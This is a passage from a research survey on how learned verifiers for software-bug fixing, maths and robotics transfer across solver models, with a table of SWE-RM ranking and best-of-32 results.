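Verifier studies more often vary which solvers' attempts the model learns from. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trained verifiers to predict whether an attempt to fix a software bug had succeeded, using attempts by the agent under test, by Claude Sonnet 4, or a mixture of the two. The ranking score in the table is the chance that the verifier rates a random successful attempt above a random failed one. The other columns show how often the verifier's choice among 32 attempts resolved the bug.

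| Training attempts | Ranking, Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Ranking, Qwen3-Coder-Max | Best of 32, Flash | Best of 32, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tested agent's own | 0.785 | 0.727 | 58.6% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4's | 0.778 | 0.728 | 58.2% | 70.6% |
| A mixture | 0.804 | 0.751 | 59.6% | 70.2% |

Verifiers trained on a different company's agent did almost as well as those trained on the tested agent's own attempts. Training on the mixture improved ranking scores by about two percentage points but had a negligible effect on the final choice. With the mixture-trained verifier, Flash resolved five more of the 500 bugs and Max four fewer than with a verifier trained on the agent's own attempts. An earlier study, *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024), also got its best verifier by mixing attempts from the tested agent and other agents.

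Other verifiers transfer poorly to new solvers. Liu and colleagues found that several did worse than expected at guiding a Llama or Qwen solver through mathematics problems, and with the Llama solver they sometimes did worse than a majority vote. The verifiers that did badly had each been trained on one model's solutions, while those that did well had been trained on solutions from several models. The better verifiers also started from stronger mathematics models, which Liu and colleagues suggest may partly explain the difference. In robotics, *Update-Free On-Policy Steering via Verifiers* (2026) swapped verifiers between two controllers trained for the same tasks, and none clearly improved the other controller's performance.

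A critic trained on several different models may still miss the mistakes a solver makes after further training. On an artificial sequence task, *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) found that a verifier trained on a model's outputs was poor at judging that model's outputs after the model went through reinforcement learning. Polezhaev and colleagues similarly found that an old critic added little once its solver had trained further on the same questions. If a solver is going to keep learning, adding its later versions to the critic's training pool may help more than adding another company's model.
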